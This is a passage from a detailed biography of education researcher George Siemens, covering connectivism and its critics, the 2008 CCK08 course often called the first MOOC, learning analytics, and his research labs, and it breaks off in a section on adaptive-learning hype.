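# George Siemens: a professional biography, from connectivism and the first MOOC to AI in learning

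## Teaching in Manitoba and the theory of connectivism, to 2007

George Siemens is a Canadian education researcher who proposed connectivism, a theory that treats learning as making and using connections in a network of people and sources. He and Stephen Downes, also Canadian, taught the 2008 course that many people consider the first MOOC (massive open online course). According to Alex Sarlin in *What Should Universities Teach When AI Knows Everything?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Edtech Insiders, Siemens is now chief AI and innovation officer at Southern New Hampshire University, a large nonprofit provider of online degrees in the United States.

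### Red River College and the blogs

In the late 1990s Siemens was an instructor at Red River College in Winnipeg, which by his account was the first college in Canada to switch entirely to laptops. In *Moving beyond "Happy, but not hopeful"*, a talk to an online-learning conference in Dublin, Siemens (2019) recalled that students began to explore, messaging one another on ICQ, an early chat program, and downloading music. He said the teachers moved their overhead slides into PowerPoint but otherwise taught as they had before.

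His explanation is that a technology affects people differently depending on the position they hold. The laptop let students do new things and gave them a new voice, while for the faculty it was a minor inconvenience that left them in charge of the lesson. He thinks people with a position to defend tend to overlook what a new tool makes possible. He may be right, but this is one teacher's memory, and he doesn't rule out more ordinary causes, such as teachers having no time to redesign their courses.

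His own learning had meanwhile moved onto the web. He had started blogging in the late 1990s, and he followed other bloggers through RSS, a web format that gathers new posts from many sites in one reader. He told Sarlin that he followed perhaps 50 or 100 people around the world who wrote about education technology, among them Downes and Alan Levine of the Maricopa community colleges in Arizona. He picked up ideas on how to set up a course site in Blackboard or Moodle, and learned a good deal he hadn't been looking for, in no planned order. Around then, before he began his doctorate, he read *Psychology of Learning*, Marcy Driscoll's textbook survey of the main theories, and decided that none of them described how he was learning.

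Siemens was recalling these events fifteen or more years later, and his account may be neater than what happened. In the essay he wrote at the time, he cites Driscoll when he defines learning and describes the older theories, which supports his recollection about the textbook. But he mentions blogging only once, in a line about the news media, and he doesn't mention RSS.

### The essay of December 2004

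Siemens published *Connectivism: A Learning Theory for the Digital Age* on his website, elearnspace, on 12 December 2004 (Siemens, 2004). A journal of distance learning republished it the next month with an editor's note that called it a "milestone article" (Siemens, 2005).

Siemens begins by arguing that behaviourism, cognitivism and constructivism all took shape before technology had much effect on how people learn, and that knowledge has since started to go out of date faster. He quotes a second-hand estimate that half of what is known today was not known ten years ago, and that the world's knowledge now doubles every 18 months. He does not explain how anyone could measure this. It is easier to accept the weaker point that, in many jobs, what a person learned at college no longer lasts a career.

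He then describes the three theories. Behaviourists treat the mind as a black box and learning as a change in observable behaviour. Cognitivists liken the learner to a computer that takes in information, handles it in short-term memory and codes it for long-term recall. Constructivists hold that learners create knowledge as they try to make sense of their experience.

He argues that all three theories place learning inside a person. Even in social constructivism, where people learn by interacting, the learning itself happens in the individual's head. So the theories leave out learning that technology stores and manipulates, and they fail to describe how organisations learn. They also overlook how people decide whether something is worth learning before they start, which hardly needed a theory when information was scarce. People now often have to act on knowledge they don't personally have,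 by drawing on somebody else's. To "know-how" and "know-what" he adds "know-where", which means knowing where to find knowledge when it is needed.

Siemens's argument depends most on its next step, which he supports least. He says that theorists naturally revise old theories as conditions change, but that at some point conditions have changed so much that revision no longer makes sense. He asserts that education has reached this point, but he doesn't try to revise constructivism and show where the attempt fails.

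Siemens draws on the study of chaos, networks, complexity and self-organisation for the new theory. He takes from chaos theory the idea that meaning already exists in a complicated situation and the learner's job is to recognise the pattern, whereas constructivists say the learner makes the meaning. He takes the node from network science. A node is any point in a network that can be connected to, such as a person, a text, a database or a machine, and well-connected nodes attract more connections. He also borrows the idea of weak ties, which are links to people outside one's usual circle. People often hear of new jobs through weak ties, and he expects new ideas to travel the same way.

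The theory itself comes as eight principles:

1. Learning and knowledge rest in a diversity of opinions.
2. To learn is to connect specialised nodes or sources of information.
3. Learning may reside in non-human appliances.
4. The capacity to know more matters more than what a person knows now.
5. Continual learning depends on looking after one's connections.
6. Seeing connections between fields, ideas and concepts is a core skill.
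7. Connectivist learning aims at currency, meaning accurate and up-to-date knowledge.
8. Deciding is itself a way of learning, because today's right answer may be wrong tomorrow.

He sums up the priorities in a slogan: "The pipe is more important than the content within the pipe."

The third principle is the strangest and the least clear. Siemens defines learning as "actionable knowledge" and allows that it can sit in an organisation or a database. On that reading, a hospital's list of drug interactions contains learning because a nurse can act on it. But a few lines later he writes that knowledge in a database has to be connected with the right people in the right context before it counts as learning, so a person is still needed. When he recalled the principle for Sarlin in 2026, by then applying it to AI agents, he remembered it as *knowledge* residing in non-human appliances, though in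 2004 he had written "learning". The later version is much easier to defend, since few people would deny that a library holds knowledge in some sense.

### One teacher and fifty blogs

Suppose a college teacher who follows 50 blogs through an RSS reader is deciding whether to give marks for posts in her class's online discussion. One morning she finds three relevant items in the reader. A teacher in another country reports that marks doubled the number of posts. A second teacher reports that marks made the posts dull. A librarian, writing on a different subject, discusses why strangers edit Wikipedia without pay. The college teacher decides against marks and has her students answer questions from people outside the class.

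A constructivist would say that she arrived with a belief, roughly that students write only for marks, and that the second post conflicted with it. To make sense of the conflict, she built a new understanding of motivation from her old one and the new reports. If she had argued the matter out in the comments, a social constructivist would count the argument as part of building that understanding. In this account, the learning is her changed understanding, and the reader only supplied material for it.

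A connectivist would say that her learning began earlier, when she chose her feeds and included a librarian's. The most important part is the connection she saw between the librarian's post and the two teachers' reports. Her knowledge of the question is distributed across herself and the three writers, and her share includes knowing where to look and noticing when a source is out of date. If the first teacher withdraws his result next month, the knowledge available to her improves as soon as she opens her feed reader. If someone deletes her list of feeds, she loses part of what she knew, which a constructivist need not accept.

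The two descriptions lead to different advice. To help her, a constructivist would give her a richer problem or a better discussion, while a connectivist would check whether her 50 blogs all agree with one another. But both accept every event in the story, and it is hard to think of anything she might do next that would make either concede.

### *Knowing Knowledge* and the two versions of the theory

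By September 2006 Siemens was at the University of Manitoba, also in Winnipeg, and connectivism had reached the trade press. In *The Value of Connectivism* (2006), a columnist for THE Journal described watching a recording of one of Siemens's web presentations and being intrigued, but wondering whether education needed another theory of learning.

In November he published *Knowing Knowledge* as an electronic book on his own website and in print through the self-publishing company Lulu, so it reached readers without going through an academic press or peer review. Kop (2006), an adult-education researcher at Swansea who blogged about the book that week, understood its main argument to be that online networks bring something new to the learning environment, and that this warrants a new theory. Siemens had already made that claim in his 2004 essay. A public argument over whether connectivism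 was a theory had begun days before the book came out, and the book didn't settle it.

Part of the trouble is that Siemens and Downes disagree about something basic, although Siemens relied on Downes for his account of what knowledge is and their work is easy to read as a single theory. In *Connectivism*, Downes (2022) describes knowledge as sets of connections between entities, where a change in one may change the other, and learning as the growth or strengthening of those connections. He means this literally, of neurons as well as people. In *Connectivism*, a critical review of the theory, Kop and Hill (2008) quote him as saying that connectivism "denies that knowledge is propositional". He says knowledge grows in a person the way a plant does, and in his view a person doesn't store sentences about the world or build models of it.

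Downes also calls the theory "connectionist", after the school of cognitive science that explains thinking through neural networks. But Siemens (2006), in a second essay called *Connectivism*, wrote that connectionism deals only with learning in the head, while connectivism is mostly about linking to sources outside it. He accepts that brains are networks too, but his subject is the person who picks her sources, keeps the useful ones and drops the rest. In the case of the teacher, Siemens would look first at her feeds, while Downes would look first at how reading them has changed her. A defence that works for Downes's version of the theory may therefore not work for Siemens's.

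### Is it a theory of learning?

The first serious attack came from Pløn Verhagen, professor of educational design at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Siemens was about to speak at a Dutch conference, and an e-learning website asked Verhagen for his opinion of the 2004 essay. Verhagen (2006), in *Connectivism*, answered on 11 November that connectivism was "not a learning theory, but a pedagogical view on education". He distinguishes the level of instruction, where learning theories belong because it concerns how learning takes place, from the level of the curriculum, which concerns what people should learn and why. He says Siemens faults the older theories for failing to answer curriculum questions, which they were never meant to answer.

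Verhagen backs this up by sorting the eight principles. He classes the capacity to know more and the skill of seeing connections as aims for a curriculum. Diversity of opinion, currency and maintaining connections are premises for a curriculum, and connecting nodes and making decisions are processes that a teacher should encourage. Only the principle about non-human appliances fits none of these groups. He also objects that a theory should offer explanations someone can check, and that the principles are too vague for that. Siemens had called connectivism an integration of chaos, network, complexity and self-organisation theories, but Verhagen could find no argument for that. He has a point, because Siemens defines chaos and mentions the butterfly effect in the essay, but uses them as analogies and relies on no result from chaos theory.

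He objects to the claim about appliances under either definition of learning. If learning means actionable knowledge, he argues, it is trivial to say that it can be stored in a database. If learning means a process, some software does learn, such as the Amazon account that builds a profile of his tastes from the books he buys, but this has nothing to do with how human beings learn. He adds that relying on knowledge held elsewhere is not new. An architect says "I built that house" while relying on what masons, carpenters and electricians know.

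Siemens replied the next day in the second essay, subtitled "Learning Theory or Pastime for the Self-Amused?" He complained that Verhagen had reviewed a two-year-old text, ignored the online conversation since then, and not emailed or called him. He saw this as an example of the static, content-centred way of knowing that connectivism was meant to replace. This doesn't answer Verhagen's review, because a reviewer may fairly judge a theory by the article that proposes it.

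In the rest of the reply, Siemens argues that people think by putting their thoughts outside themselves, in speech, writing and images, and that most learning theories get this backwards by treating learning as mainly a matter of internalising. He cites vision researchers who suggest that the objects of thought are not always inside the brain, and Edwin Hutchins's work on distributed cognition, which treats thinking as something people and their tools do together. He also gives connectivism's answers to five questions that a learning theory ought to address. In his account, learning happens in a network, through recognising patterns, and the network's diversity influences it. Memory consists of adaptive patterns that represent the network's current state. Transfer, the use of learning in a new setting, happens by adding nodes. He says the theory best suits complex, fast-changing subjects.

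These answers meet the charge that connectivism does not address how learning takes place, but each is only a phrase long and none leads to a prediction. He also lists four conditions that a well-constructed theory must satisfy, among them clearly defined terms and an account of the psychology involved, but never checks connectivism against them. At the end he writes, "Whether connectivism plays this role is irrelevant." He says it matters more that educators think about how learning has changed. Downes, who supported him, wished he had "taken more time and written a shorter paper" that showed more clearly what was new.

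Verhagen's main objection to Siemens's version of connectivism still stands, though he overstates it a little. "Learning is connecting nodes" is at least the beginning of a claim about process, and Verhagen's own classification has a place for it. But the claim lacks a mechanism and a way to test whether it is false.

### Do older theories already cover it?

Verhagen had also said that the principles were old, without naming anyone who had stated them earlier. Kop and Hill name several people, mostly drawn from Bill Kerr, who argued against connectivism at the University of Manitoba's online conference on the theory in early 2007. Lev Vygotsky had described how a learner's thinking develops through language and other people's help. Seymour Papert had described learning as an interaction between a child and objects such as Lego or a computer. Andy Clark had argued that mind, brain and environment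 work together, and Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger that people learn by joining a community of practice. Kerr argued that the internet has made networks larger and easier to see, but that this change of scale is not a new idea about learning.

Kop and Hill's verdict is more guarded than Kerr's. They write that a new account of knowledge may be emerging, but that connectivism's contribution doesn't "warrant it being treated as a separate learning theory". They see an important role for it in new ways of teaching that give control to the learner. They also warn that nearly all the students in Kop's own research still wanted a tutor to guide them and check what they found.

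This is the strongest of the objections to Siemens, and his reply to Verhagen strengthens it. He defended the idea of learning outside the head by citing Hutchins, who had already worked it out. Downes can avoid the objection, because a theory without mental models does differ from constructivism. But this moves him closer to the connectionists, who preceded him. The distance-education scholar Tony Bates (2022), in *A Review of Stephen Downes' Theory of Connectivism*, considers the theory an important attempt but applies an old put-down to it: "what is true is not new and what is new is not true". *Generativism* (2026), which proposes a learning theory for generative AI, still describes connectivism's status as debated.

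Kop and Hill also noted in 2008 that connectivism had no large body of empirical research behind it. The research has grown somewhat since then. In 2019 Downes surveyed later studies, in fields from language teaching to health care, and found that most outcomes were positive or neutral. If these results are reliable, they are evidence that connectivist teaching can work, but not that learning consists of connections. They are therefore consistent with Verhagen's view that connectivism is a way of teaching.

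### How does a learner recognise a connection?

Marc Clarà and Elena Barberà, two researchers in Barcelona, raised a different problem in *Three problems with the connectivist conception of learning* (2014). They asked how, if learning means recognising patterns of connection, a learner can recognise a pattern without already knowing that it is one. The problem goes back to Plato. Downes quotes their two possible solutions in *On the Three or Four Problems of Connectivism*. Either people have some concepts innately, or, as Vygotsky held, another person shares a concept with them and they use it together until they can use it alone. In a companion paper, whose abstract appears in UOC's *MOOCs Observatory*, Clarà and Barberà call the connectivist view "inadequate and problematic" and recommend a Vygotskian psychology in its place.

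They also object that connectivism treats a teacher as one more node, when her role may be to help a student connect with something else. And they argue that it can't explain how a concept develops. A four-year-old and a twenty-year-old both have the concept of a family, for example, but it works quite differently in their thinking.

In his October 2013 reply, Downes considers the paradox solved. Simple systems organise themselves into patterns that nobody supplied, and well-known rules describe how neural networks strengthen some connections and weaken others as signals arrive. He also answers that the connections behind the concept "family" change over a lifetime, and that connectivism doesn't require them to stay fixed. His argument seems right in principle. Neural networks learn to sort their inputs into categories that nobody has defined for them, so recognition can't always require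 a concept in advance.

However, this answer defends Downes's version of connectivism. Siemens's learner is a person looking at 50 feeds and deciding which items are related. He calls the ability to see connections a core skill but doesn't explain how people acquire it. An experienced teacher sees at once that the librarian's post about Wikipedia is relevant to her marking problem, but a new teacher with the same feeds may see three unrelated items, and a theory about neurons won't help her connect them. Clarà and Barberà, as Downes quotes them, think this is why many people in connectivist open courses feel lost, especially those who are poor at directing their own study.

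Siemens later partly agreed with them. In the Dublin talk he said that learning has to form something coherent, but networks come in fragments, so people can believe they understand a subject until somebody questions them about it. Although his eight principles of 2004 don't mention teachers, he concluded that "we still need teachers" to ask those questions and to guide students through the disorder.

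## The first MOOC, Athabasca University and learning analytics, 2008 to 2013

Siemens was associate director of research and development at the University of Manitoba's Learning Technologies Centre, according to a profile from the LINK Research Lab, which he later ran in Texas. In autumn 2008 he and Downes taught an online course at the university called Connectivism and Connective Knowledge, usually shortened to CCK08. In his Dublin talk, Siemens said he had been trying to convince people that networked learning was the future, and that academics in particular had resisted. So he and Downes decided to let people try it, since, in his words, "networks must be lived to be understood."

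Verhagen had called connectivism a view of how to teach rather than a theory of learning. If he was right, CCK08 was the first large trial of connectivism as a way of teaching.

### How the course ran

Students could take the course for credit or join free. Downes (2009), in *Access2OER*, counted 24 students who paid fees and 2,200 people who signed up without paying. Cormier and Siemens (2010), in *Through the Open Door*, gave figures of 25 and over 2,300. Both groups had the same readings, forums and live sessions, but only the paying students handed in assignments for marking. Siemens marked them because Downes didn't want to. Dave Cormier, of the University of Prince Edward Island, helped with the course's technical side.

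The course had a small group of paying students and a large group who took it for free. Siemens persuaded the university to allow open enrolment by attaching a paid enrolment to the course, and Downes thought the publicity from the open course then attracted the paying students.

The two instructors spread the course across many websites. Participants could write on their own blogs, and gRSShopper, a program Downes had written, used RSS feeds to collect posts from 170 participants' blogs. Downes drew on these posts for the Daily, an email of links and his own comments that he sent to 1,870 subscribers. Readers could comment on a post or reply on their own blogs, and those replies would be collected and shared in the same way. People could also talk in a Moodle forum, attend live sessions in a web-conferencing system called Elluminate, or join one of three groups in the virtual world Second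 Life, two of them in Spanish.

Each week had a topic, but participants did not all have to learn the same material. Downes (2012), in *Creating the Connectivist Course*, explained that presenting connectivism as content to memorise would have contradicted the theory. Nobody could read everything, and participants complained about the volume. The instructors told them to sample what interested them and treat choosing as the first thing to learn. This advice follows from the theory, but it was also a convenient answer to the complaint.

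CCK08 was the first course to be called a MOOC, and it was also unusually large and had no central site. But it was not the first open online course. Fini (2009), in *The Technological Dimension of a Massive Open Online Course*, points to earlier ones by David Wiley and Alec Couros, and Downes names both men as influences.

### Who coined "MOOC"?

The term "MOOC" is usually credited to Cormier, and the evidence supports this. In the 2026 podcast, Sarlin credited Siemens with coining it, and Siemens didn't correct him.

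In a blog post of 2 October 2008, a few weeks into the course, Cormier (2008) traced the word "MOOC" to a Skype chat with Siemens. Cormier was planning an online show about the course and wanted to know what to call it. They tried several names, and Cormier put "MOOC" on the course wiki. He introduced this account with "to the best of my knowledge" and didn't say which of them typed the word first. In a later video, quoted in the linguists' mailing list thread *Dating of "MOOC"*, he said he coined it. The Commonwealth of Learning's *What is a MOOC?* credits him too. Siemens helped spread the term, since Downes listed him in 2008 among four people already using it, but no source from the time gives him the credit that Sarlin did.

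### What the participants thought

Two studies asked participants about the course. One was *The Ideals and Reality of Participating in a MOOC* (2010), by Mackness, Mak and Williams, who had all taken the course. They collected email addresses from the forums and blogs, left out people who had only set up a profile or a blog, and sent a questionnaire to 301 people, including the two instructors. Ninety replied. The researchers then emailed interview questions to 58 volunteers, and the paper's findings are based mainly on the 22 who answered.

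They wanted to know how far the course had delivered the autonomy, diversity, openness and interaction that Downes considers essential to a connectivist course. Thirteen of the 22 respondents rated the importance of autonomy at 9 or 10 out of 10. One said that a stricter timetable would have kept them from joining. But people new to the subject or the tools wanted more guidance, and one complained that the course "was all over the place".

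The forums caused more trouble. In the first weeks, 560 people posted over a thousand messages in the introductions forum alone. The instructors intervened little, so nobody stopped the trolls, and some participants retreated to their blogs. Others formed small groups of like-minded people, and one participant followed only four to ten people out of more than 2,000. Mackness and colleagues conclude that the four qualities can undermine one another. Opening a course to everyone brings in people who need support, but a course of that size can't support them, so they protect themselves by connecting with fewer people. The researchers recommend light moderation and clear rules about unacceptable behaviour.

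One instructor also said he was frustrated that his account of the neural, conceptual and social levels of networked learning wasn't getting through. This was probably Siemens, because although the paper doesn't name the instructor, it credits the same three levels to Siemens elsewhere.

Downes later dismissed the paper as of limited value because it relied on a survey of 22 people. The sample is small, as the researchers acknowledge, but it probably makes the course look better than it was. They contacted only people who had been active and then interviewed those who volunteered, so anyone who gave up in confusion in the first week is missing. The paper puts sustained participation at 14 percent of those who registered, but it also reports that about 150 people were interacting at various times, which would be closer to 7 percent. Many of the others may have been reading quietly, and nobody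 knows how much they learned.

Fini, at the University of Florence, ran a separate survey as the course was ending. He emailed 415 people, advertised the survey online and received 83 complete responses. The respondents' average age was 48, most worked in education, and none described themselves as beginners with technology. Even in this group, 37 called the way the course organised its information confusing or overwhelming, although 55 chose a favourable word such as "clear".

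Eleven of the 13 respondents taking the course for credit completed it, compared with four of the 70 who were not. The main reason people gave for stopping was lack of time. Fini reasonably doubts that "drop-out" is the right word for somebody who came for one topic and left satisfied, but his figures don't show who left satisfied and who gave up.

His most awkward finding for connectivism concerns the tools. Of the 83 respondents, 77 used the Daily, the favourite tool, throughout the course, while 25 never used RSS. Siemens's theory has learners choosing and maintaining their own sources, but these learners mostly let Downes do it for them. Several praised the Daily as a filter, and a few objected that it reflected one man's prejudices. Siemens conceded to Sarlin that they had "just centralized the voices in a daily email".

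Cormier had noticed another problem while the course was still running. He thought Siemens and Downes had a huge number of conversations to handle, and doubted that the model was sustainable or would suit a teacher who didn't already spend much of their time online. He also wanted people to know beforehand what skills they would need for the course.

By 2010 Siemens was giving the teacher a larger role. In their article, he and Cormier acknowledge that learners often feel disoriented in the first weeks of an open course, and they list seven roles for the educator, adapted from one of Siemens's blog posts. These include drawing attention to important ideas, arranging readings, helping people find their way, and staying visibly present when activity drops. The roles added substantially to the principles of 2004 and fit what the participants had asked for.

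### cMOOCs and xMOOCs

Most people first heard of MOOCs through a different kind of course. In autumn 2011 Stanford University offered three computing courses free online, and 160,000 people enrolled in the one on artificial intelligence. The companies Udacity and Coursera grew out of these courses, and MIT and Harvard set up the non-profit edX in 2012. People began to use the term "cMOOC", with the "c" for connectivist, for courses like CCK08, and "xMOOC" for the new ones.

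A student learning to program in an xMOOC watches a recorded lecture, submits an exercise and gets a mark from a computer. Everyone works through the same material in the same order, and students use the forum mainly to ask for help. In a cMOOC, the student would choose from a large amount of material, write about what she was trying to do, and depend on other participants to respond. A complete beginner can follow an xMOOC step by step, while a cMOOC provides people to learn with but works best for students who already know enough to join the discussion. One CCK08 interviewee stopped because they could no longer understand what the others were discussing.

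Siemens told Sarlin that his first reaction to the xMOOCs was that "they're not what we wanted". His view had already softened by 2019, when he said in Dublin that educators like to complain about how MOOCs teach, but that for many people in developing regions the choice is between a MOOC and no access to learning. He said that the providers were approaching 200 million registered students, and cited a survey in which 59 percent of data scientists had learned their skills through MOOCs or by teaching themselves. Neither figure shows how much people learn from MOOCs, because registering for a course is not the same as learning from it, and the survey result combines MOOCs with every other kind of self-study.

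His 2026 argument is better because it doesn't depend on those numbers. He cited CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, which people can now take in countries where they had no access to anything like it. They may not find a community there, he said, but they do gain a capability, and he would "be an idiot" not to credit that. He still prefers social learning, but he now thinks a student may need a conventional course before she can take part in the kind of discussion he values, and that it would be arrogant to insist that everybody start his way.

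This concession limits the scope of his theory. If some learners need an ordered introduction before a network is useful to them, then connectivism describes how fairly advanced learners learn, and another theory has to explain how they got started. His 2004 essay made no exception for beginners.

### Athabasca and the doctorate

Siemens moved to Athabasca University, a distance-teaching university in Alberta, and spent about four years there, until 2013. He worked at its Technology Enhanced Knowledge Research Institute (TEKRI), but sources differ on his title. It is "strategist and researcher" in his byline on the 2010 article with Cormier. Profiles from EdSurge's *George Siemens* and the LINK Research Lab list him as associate director, and The EvoLLLution's *George Siemens* lists him as director. He may have held more than one of these titles in turn. "Associate director" has the best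 support for his later years there because his next research centre used it, though profiles like these often copy one another.

During this period Siemens also finished his doctorate. His thesis, *Orientation* (Siemens, 2012), addressed part of a question the 2004 essay had left open about how people learn to see connections. He studied how people fit scattered pieces of information into a coherent picture, which he calls sensemaking, and how they find their way among those pieces, which he calls wayfinding. The people he studied were in an open online course with over 2,200 participants, a description that fits CCK08.

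He used social network analysis to map who took part with whom. He studied the techniques learners used with grounded theory, in which a researcher builds a theory from the data instead of testing one chosen in advance. From this work he developed the Sensemaking Wayfinding Information Model (SWIM), which describes how people orient themselves through their own activity, their social networks and technology. Its central elements are forming an identity, navigating, interacting with others and "sensegiving", which is roughly the attempt to help other people see a subject as you do. Making things also mattered, such as naming a concept, drawing a diagram or recording a video.

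The thesis gives connectivism some of the detail it lacked. In 2004, the theory described learners as picking good sources and noticing patterns, and the thesis adds that they also talk, draw and explain. But a constructivist would also accept that learners come to understand a subject by making diagrams of it, so the model doesn't help much to separate the two theories. The model is also based on a single course, full of people who had chosen to study learning.

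The records are inconsistent about which university awarded Siemens's doctorate. The University of the Highlands and Islands, in Scotland, holds the thesis, and its catalogue describes the doctorate as "awarded by OU/Aberdeen", where OU is presumably the Open University. The same entry lists the University of Edinburgh as the awarding institution. The ProQuest dissertation database lists *Orientation* under the Highlands and Islands, while Siemens's profiles consistently list Aberdeen. Most likely, he did the research through the Highlands and Islands and Aberdeen awarded the degree.

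The date and field of his doctorate are also uncertain. The EvoLLLution gives 2011, but the Highlands and Islands catalogue dates the award to 2 May 2012. He may have completed the work in one year and received the degree in the next. The University of South Australia, where he later worked, gives the field as sustainability, an odd label for a study of online learners. ProQuest files the thesis under social networks, which describes it better. Neither catalogue mentions psychology, the field some biographies give.

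### From course data to learning analytics

Participants in CCK08 left a record whenever they attended a live session or posted in a forum. In the Dublin talk, Siemens called this data a by-product of the course and said it had led to a new line of interest just as technology companies were turning to "big data". In 2010 he emailed colleagues around the world, asking them to help organise a conference on using data in learning. He said that blogs had led to connectivism, connectivism to MOOCs, and MOOCs to learning analytics.

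That was Siemens's route into learning analytics, but the field had other roots. The *Learning analytics* entry in EduTech Wiki, an education-technology wiki at the University of Geneva, says that small-scale learning analytics is another name for tools that show teachers and students what is going on in a class, and that such tools have a long history. CCK08 was also an awkward source of data because its participants were spread across so many sites. Downes says that students took part in ways the instructors didn't know about. A university's course platform, where students all log in and work in one place, produces a far more complete record.

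The conference took place in Banff, Alberta, in 2011, with Siemens as chair. He became a founding president of the Society for Learning Analytics Research, which formed around the conference. The society adopted a definition of learning analytics as measuring, collecting, analysing and reporting data about learners and their contexts in order to understand and optimise learning and the settings in which it happens. EduTech Wiki calls this definition political because it builds the promise of better education into the meaning of the term. The criticism is reasonable, since a university can analyse its students' data without teaching them any better.

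The second conference, in Vancouver in 2012, attracted more than 200 registrations, up from 99, and submissions rose from 38 to 90 (Siemens, 2012). In the paper for his keynote there, Siemens also wrote that it was still uncertain whether learning analytics would become its own field or whether existing fields would absorb its techniques.

Siemens made the best-known case for learning analytics in *Penetrating the Fog*, an article he wrote with Phil Long of the University of Queensland in September 2011. They called big data and analytics the most dramatic factor shaping the future of higher education, ahead of new devices and classroom designs. Calls for reform were growing, and prominent investors and businesspeople were questioning whether higher education was worth the time and money, but Siemens and Long thought these calls gave no basis for deciding what to change or how. They thought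 analytics could provide one. In the abstract of a reprint, they complain that universities gather an astonishing amount of data about students but use it inefficiently, often after long delays.

The argument depends on computers now being able to record much more of how students learn. In their article, published by EDUCAUSE, the association for university technology, the two men observe that a hallway conversation vanishes as soon as it ends. Online, every click, post and page view can leave a trace. Analysts can use those traces to see what students are doing, and perhaps to spot those about to drop out while there is still time to help.

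They also separated learning analytics from academic analytics, a distinction that Emory University's *Essential Reading* summarises. Academic analytics mostly compares an institution's performance with that of its peers, while learning analytics focuses on the classroom and the department, where the learning takes place. For example, a rise in a university's graduation rate would be a subject for academic analytics, and learning analytics would examine why half a class stopped opening the readings in week four.

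Siemens and Long were right that universities waste much of what they know about their students. Inferring learning from records of online activity is harder. A student who opens every page may understand none of them, and most of the people who registered for CCK08 left little record of their activity, however much they read. A warning that a student may drop out is useful only if somebody has the time and means to help her. Recording students' clicks can help a teacher, but it is also a form of surveillance, which Siemens complained about in the Dublin talk when he described life online.

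### The MOOC Research Initiative

In 2013, his last year at Athabasca, Siemens led the MOOC Research Initiative, a grant programme that the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded and the university administered. Researchers submitted 266 proposals. Reviewers asked for fuller versions of 78, and 28 received funding.

Dragan Gašević, Siemens and two colleagues published an analysis of the proposals in 2014. They sorted them into themes such as student engagement, course design, motivation and social learning. Social learning attracted the most interest, and proposals on it were the most successful at winning funds. Proposals that planned to use learning analytics also did better than the rest. About three-quarters of the accepted proposals came from education researchers, and the team worried that education and technical researchers were working separately.

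The analysis shows what researchers wanted to study and what reviewers were willing to fund, not how well MOOCs taught. Siemens was also assessing a programme he had led, in a field he had helped to found. Even so, the theme that did best was how students learn from one another, which he and Downes had built CCK08 to try out. That is a little surprising, because by 2013 the famous MOOCs were lecture courses with automatic marking.

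## Research centres in Texas and South Australia, 2013 to 2022

In December 2013 Siemens led a conference on MOOCs at the University of Texas at Arlington (UTA) for researchers and teachers from North America and Europe. By early January he had joined the university to direct a new centre, the Learning Innovation and Networked Knowledge Research Lab (LINK Lab), according to Campus Technology's *George Siemens to Lead Digital Learning Research at UT-Arlington* (2014). The lab would open that spring.

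### The LINK Lab

Siemens wanted to find out how digital networks change the way a society produces knowledge, and what role that leaves for universities. In an interview with Campus Technology, he raised narrower questions about how a university can predict which students are at risk and how it should give credit for what people learn at work or on Coursera. He also asked what happens to teaching when people rely on technology as a "cognitive assistant" rather than just a tool.

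His example of networked knowledge was the SARS epidemic of 2003. Laboratories around the world identified the coronavirus that caused it in just over two months, largely by emailing one another and sharing results. This is a good example of experts pooling what they know, but it provides little evidence about how beginners learn, which was where CCK08 had had problems.

The lab's projects were varied, and Siemens admitted in 2015 that he wasn't sure what connected them. With money from Intel, researchers worked on a model of learners that included their circumstances and study habits as well as what they knew. Two grants from the US National Science Foundation paid for work on language and on the roles people play on sites like Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. Siemens, Gašević and Shane Dawson also edited *Preparing for the Digital University* (2015), a review of research on distance, blended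 and online learning. In 2016 the lab began a project on the data that online communities leave behind, which the University of Texas at Arlington announced in *UTA to design new models for networked group learning* (2016).

### A course with two paths

The lab's best-documented experiment was Data, Analytics and Learning, a nine-week course that opened on edX in October 2014. More than 20 people met at Arlington to design it and decided to put an xMOOC and a cMOOC inside the same course.

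On the set path, learners watched videos on edX, did the exercises and used the course forum. On the social path, they used ProSolo, a program in which they could set their own goals, follow other learners and submit evidence of a skill for peers or teachers to confirm. They could also write on their own blogs or on Twitter, and a daily email collected the posts, as Downes's email had in 2008. Learners could change paths at any time and complete the course on either one.

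Crosslin, Dellinger and colleagues (2018), in *Customizable Modalities for Individualized Learning*, examined how people used edX and ProSolo. Of the 23,330 people who enrolled, 13,535 showed any activity. In the first week, 6,993 people were active on edX and 1,025 in ProSolo. edX had about 1,400 active learners from the sixth week onward, a fifth of its first-week number, while ProSolo had about 60 from the seventh week, or 6 percent of its first-week number. Only four people used both platforms every week to the end.

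The comparison between the two ways of learning wasn't fair, because some automated tutoring exercises in weeks five and six worked only on edX, and ProSolo had bugs. Most ProSolo users were also on edX, so people who gave up on ProSolo hadn't necessarily left the course.

Twelve learners also answered written questions, and most liked having the choice. Some stayed on edX because they already knew it or couldn't work out ProSolo. One said they started on edX to see the content and then went off to "tinker". That pattern fits Siemens's later view that a student may need a conventional course before she can benefit from social learning, but answers from twelve volunteers aren't enough to establish it.

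*Challenges and Opportunities of Dual-Layer MOOCs* (Rosé, Ferschke and colleagues, 2015), which Siemens also co-wrote, describes trials of other kinds of social support in the course. One tool paired learners for a live chat, in which a software agent posed the discussion questions. Learners who took part had an almost 50 percent lower risk of dropping out, after the researchers allowed for how many videos people clicked on and how much they used the forums. This is encouraging, but learners chose whether to chat, and those who looked for a partner were probably keener in ways that clicks don't measure. The team hadn't yet tested whether anyone learned more. They also found that learners on edX were sometimes confused by having the course spread across so many places. People had made the same complaint six years earlier.

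### "Adios Ed Tech"

In September 2015 Siemens published a blog post called "Adios Ed Tech. Hola something else." The news site EdSurge reprinted it within days under another title. The education-technology critic Audrey Watters writes in *Matter and Dystopia* (2025) that the original post has since been deleted.

Siemens was reacting partly to Knewton, a company whose software tested a student, chose a lesson to suit her and tested her again. Its founder, Jose Ferreira, had said that "this robot tutor can essentially read your mind." A month after Siemens's post, Ferreira was making a softer claim, quoted in GBH's *Meet the mind reading robo tutor in the sky* (2015), that the tutor could "semi-read your mind" and work out a student's strengths and weaknesses "down to the percentile". Watters recalls an earlier boast that Knewton could tell a student she learned maths best between 8:40 and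 9:13 in the morning.

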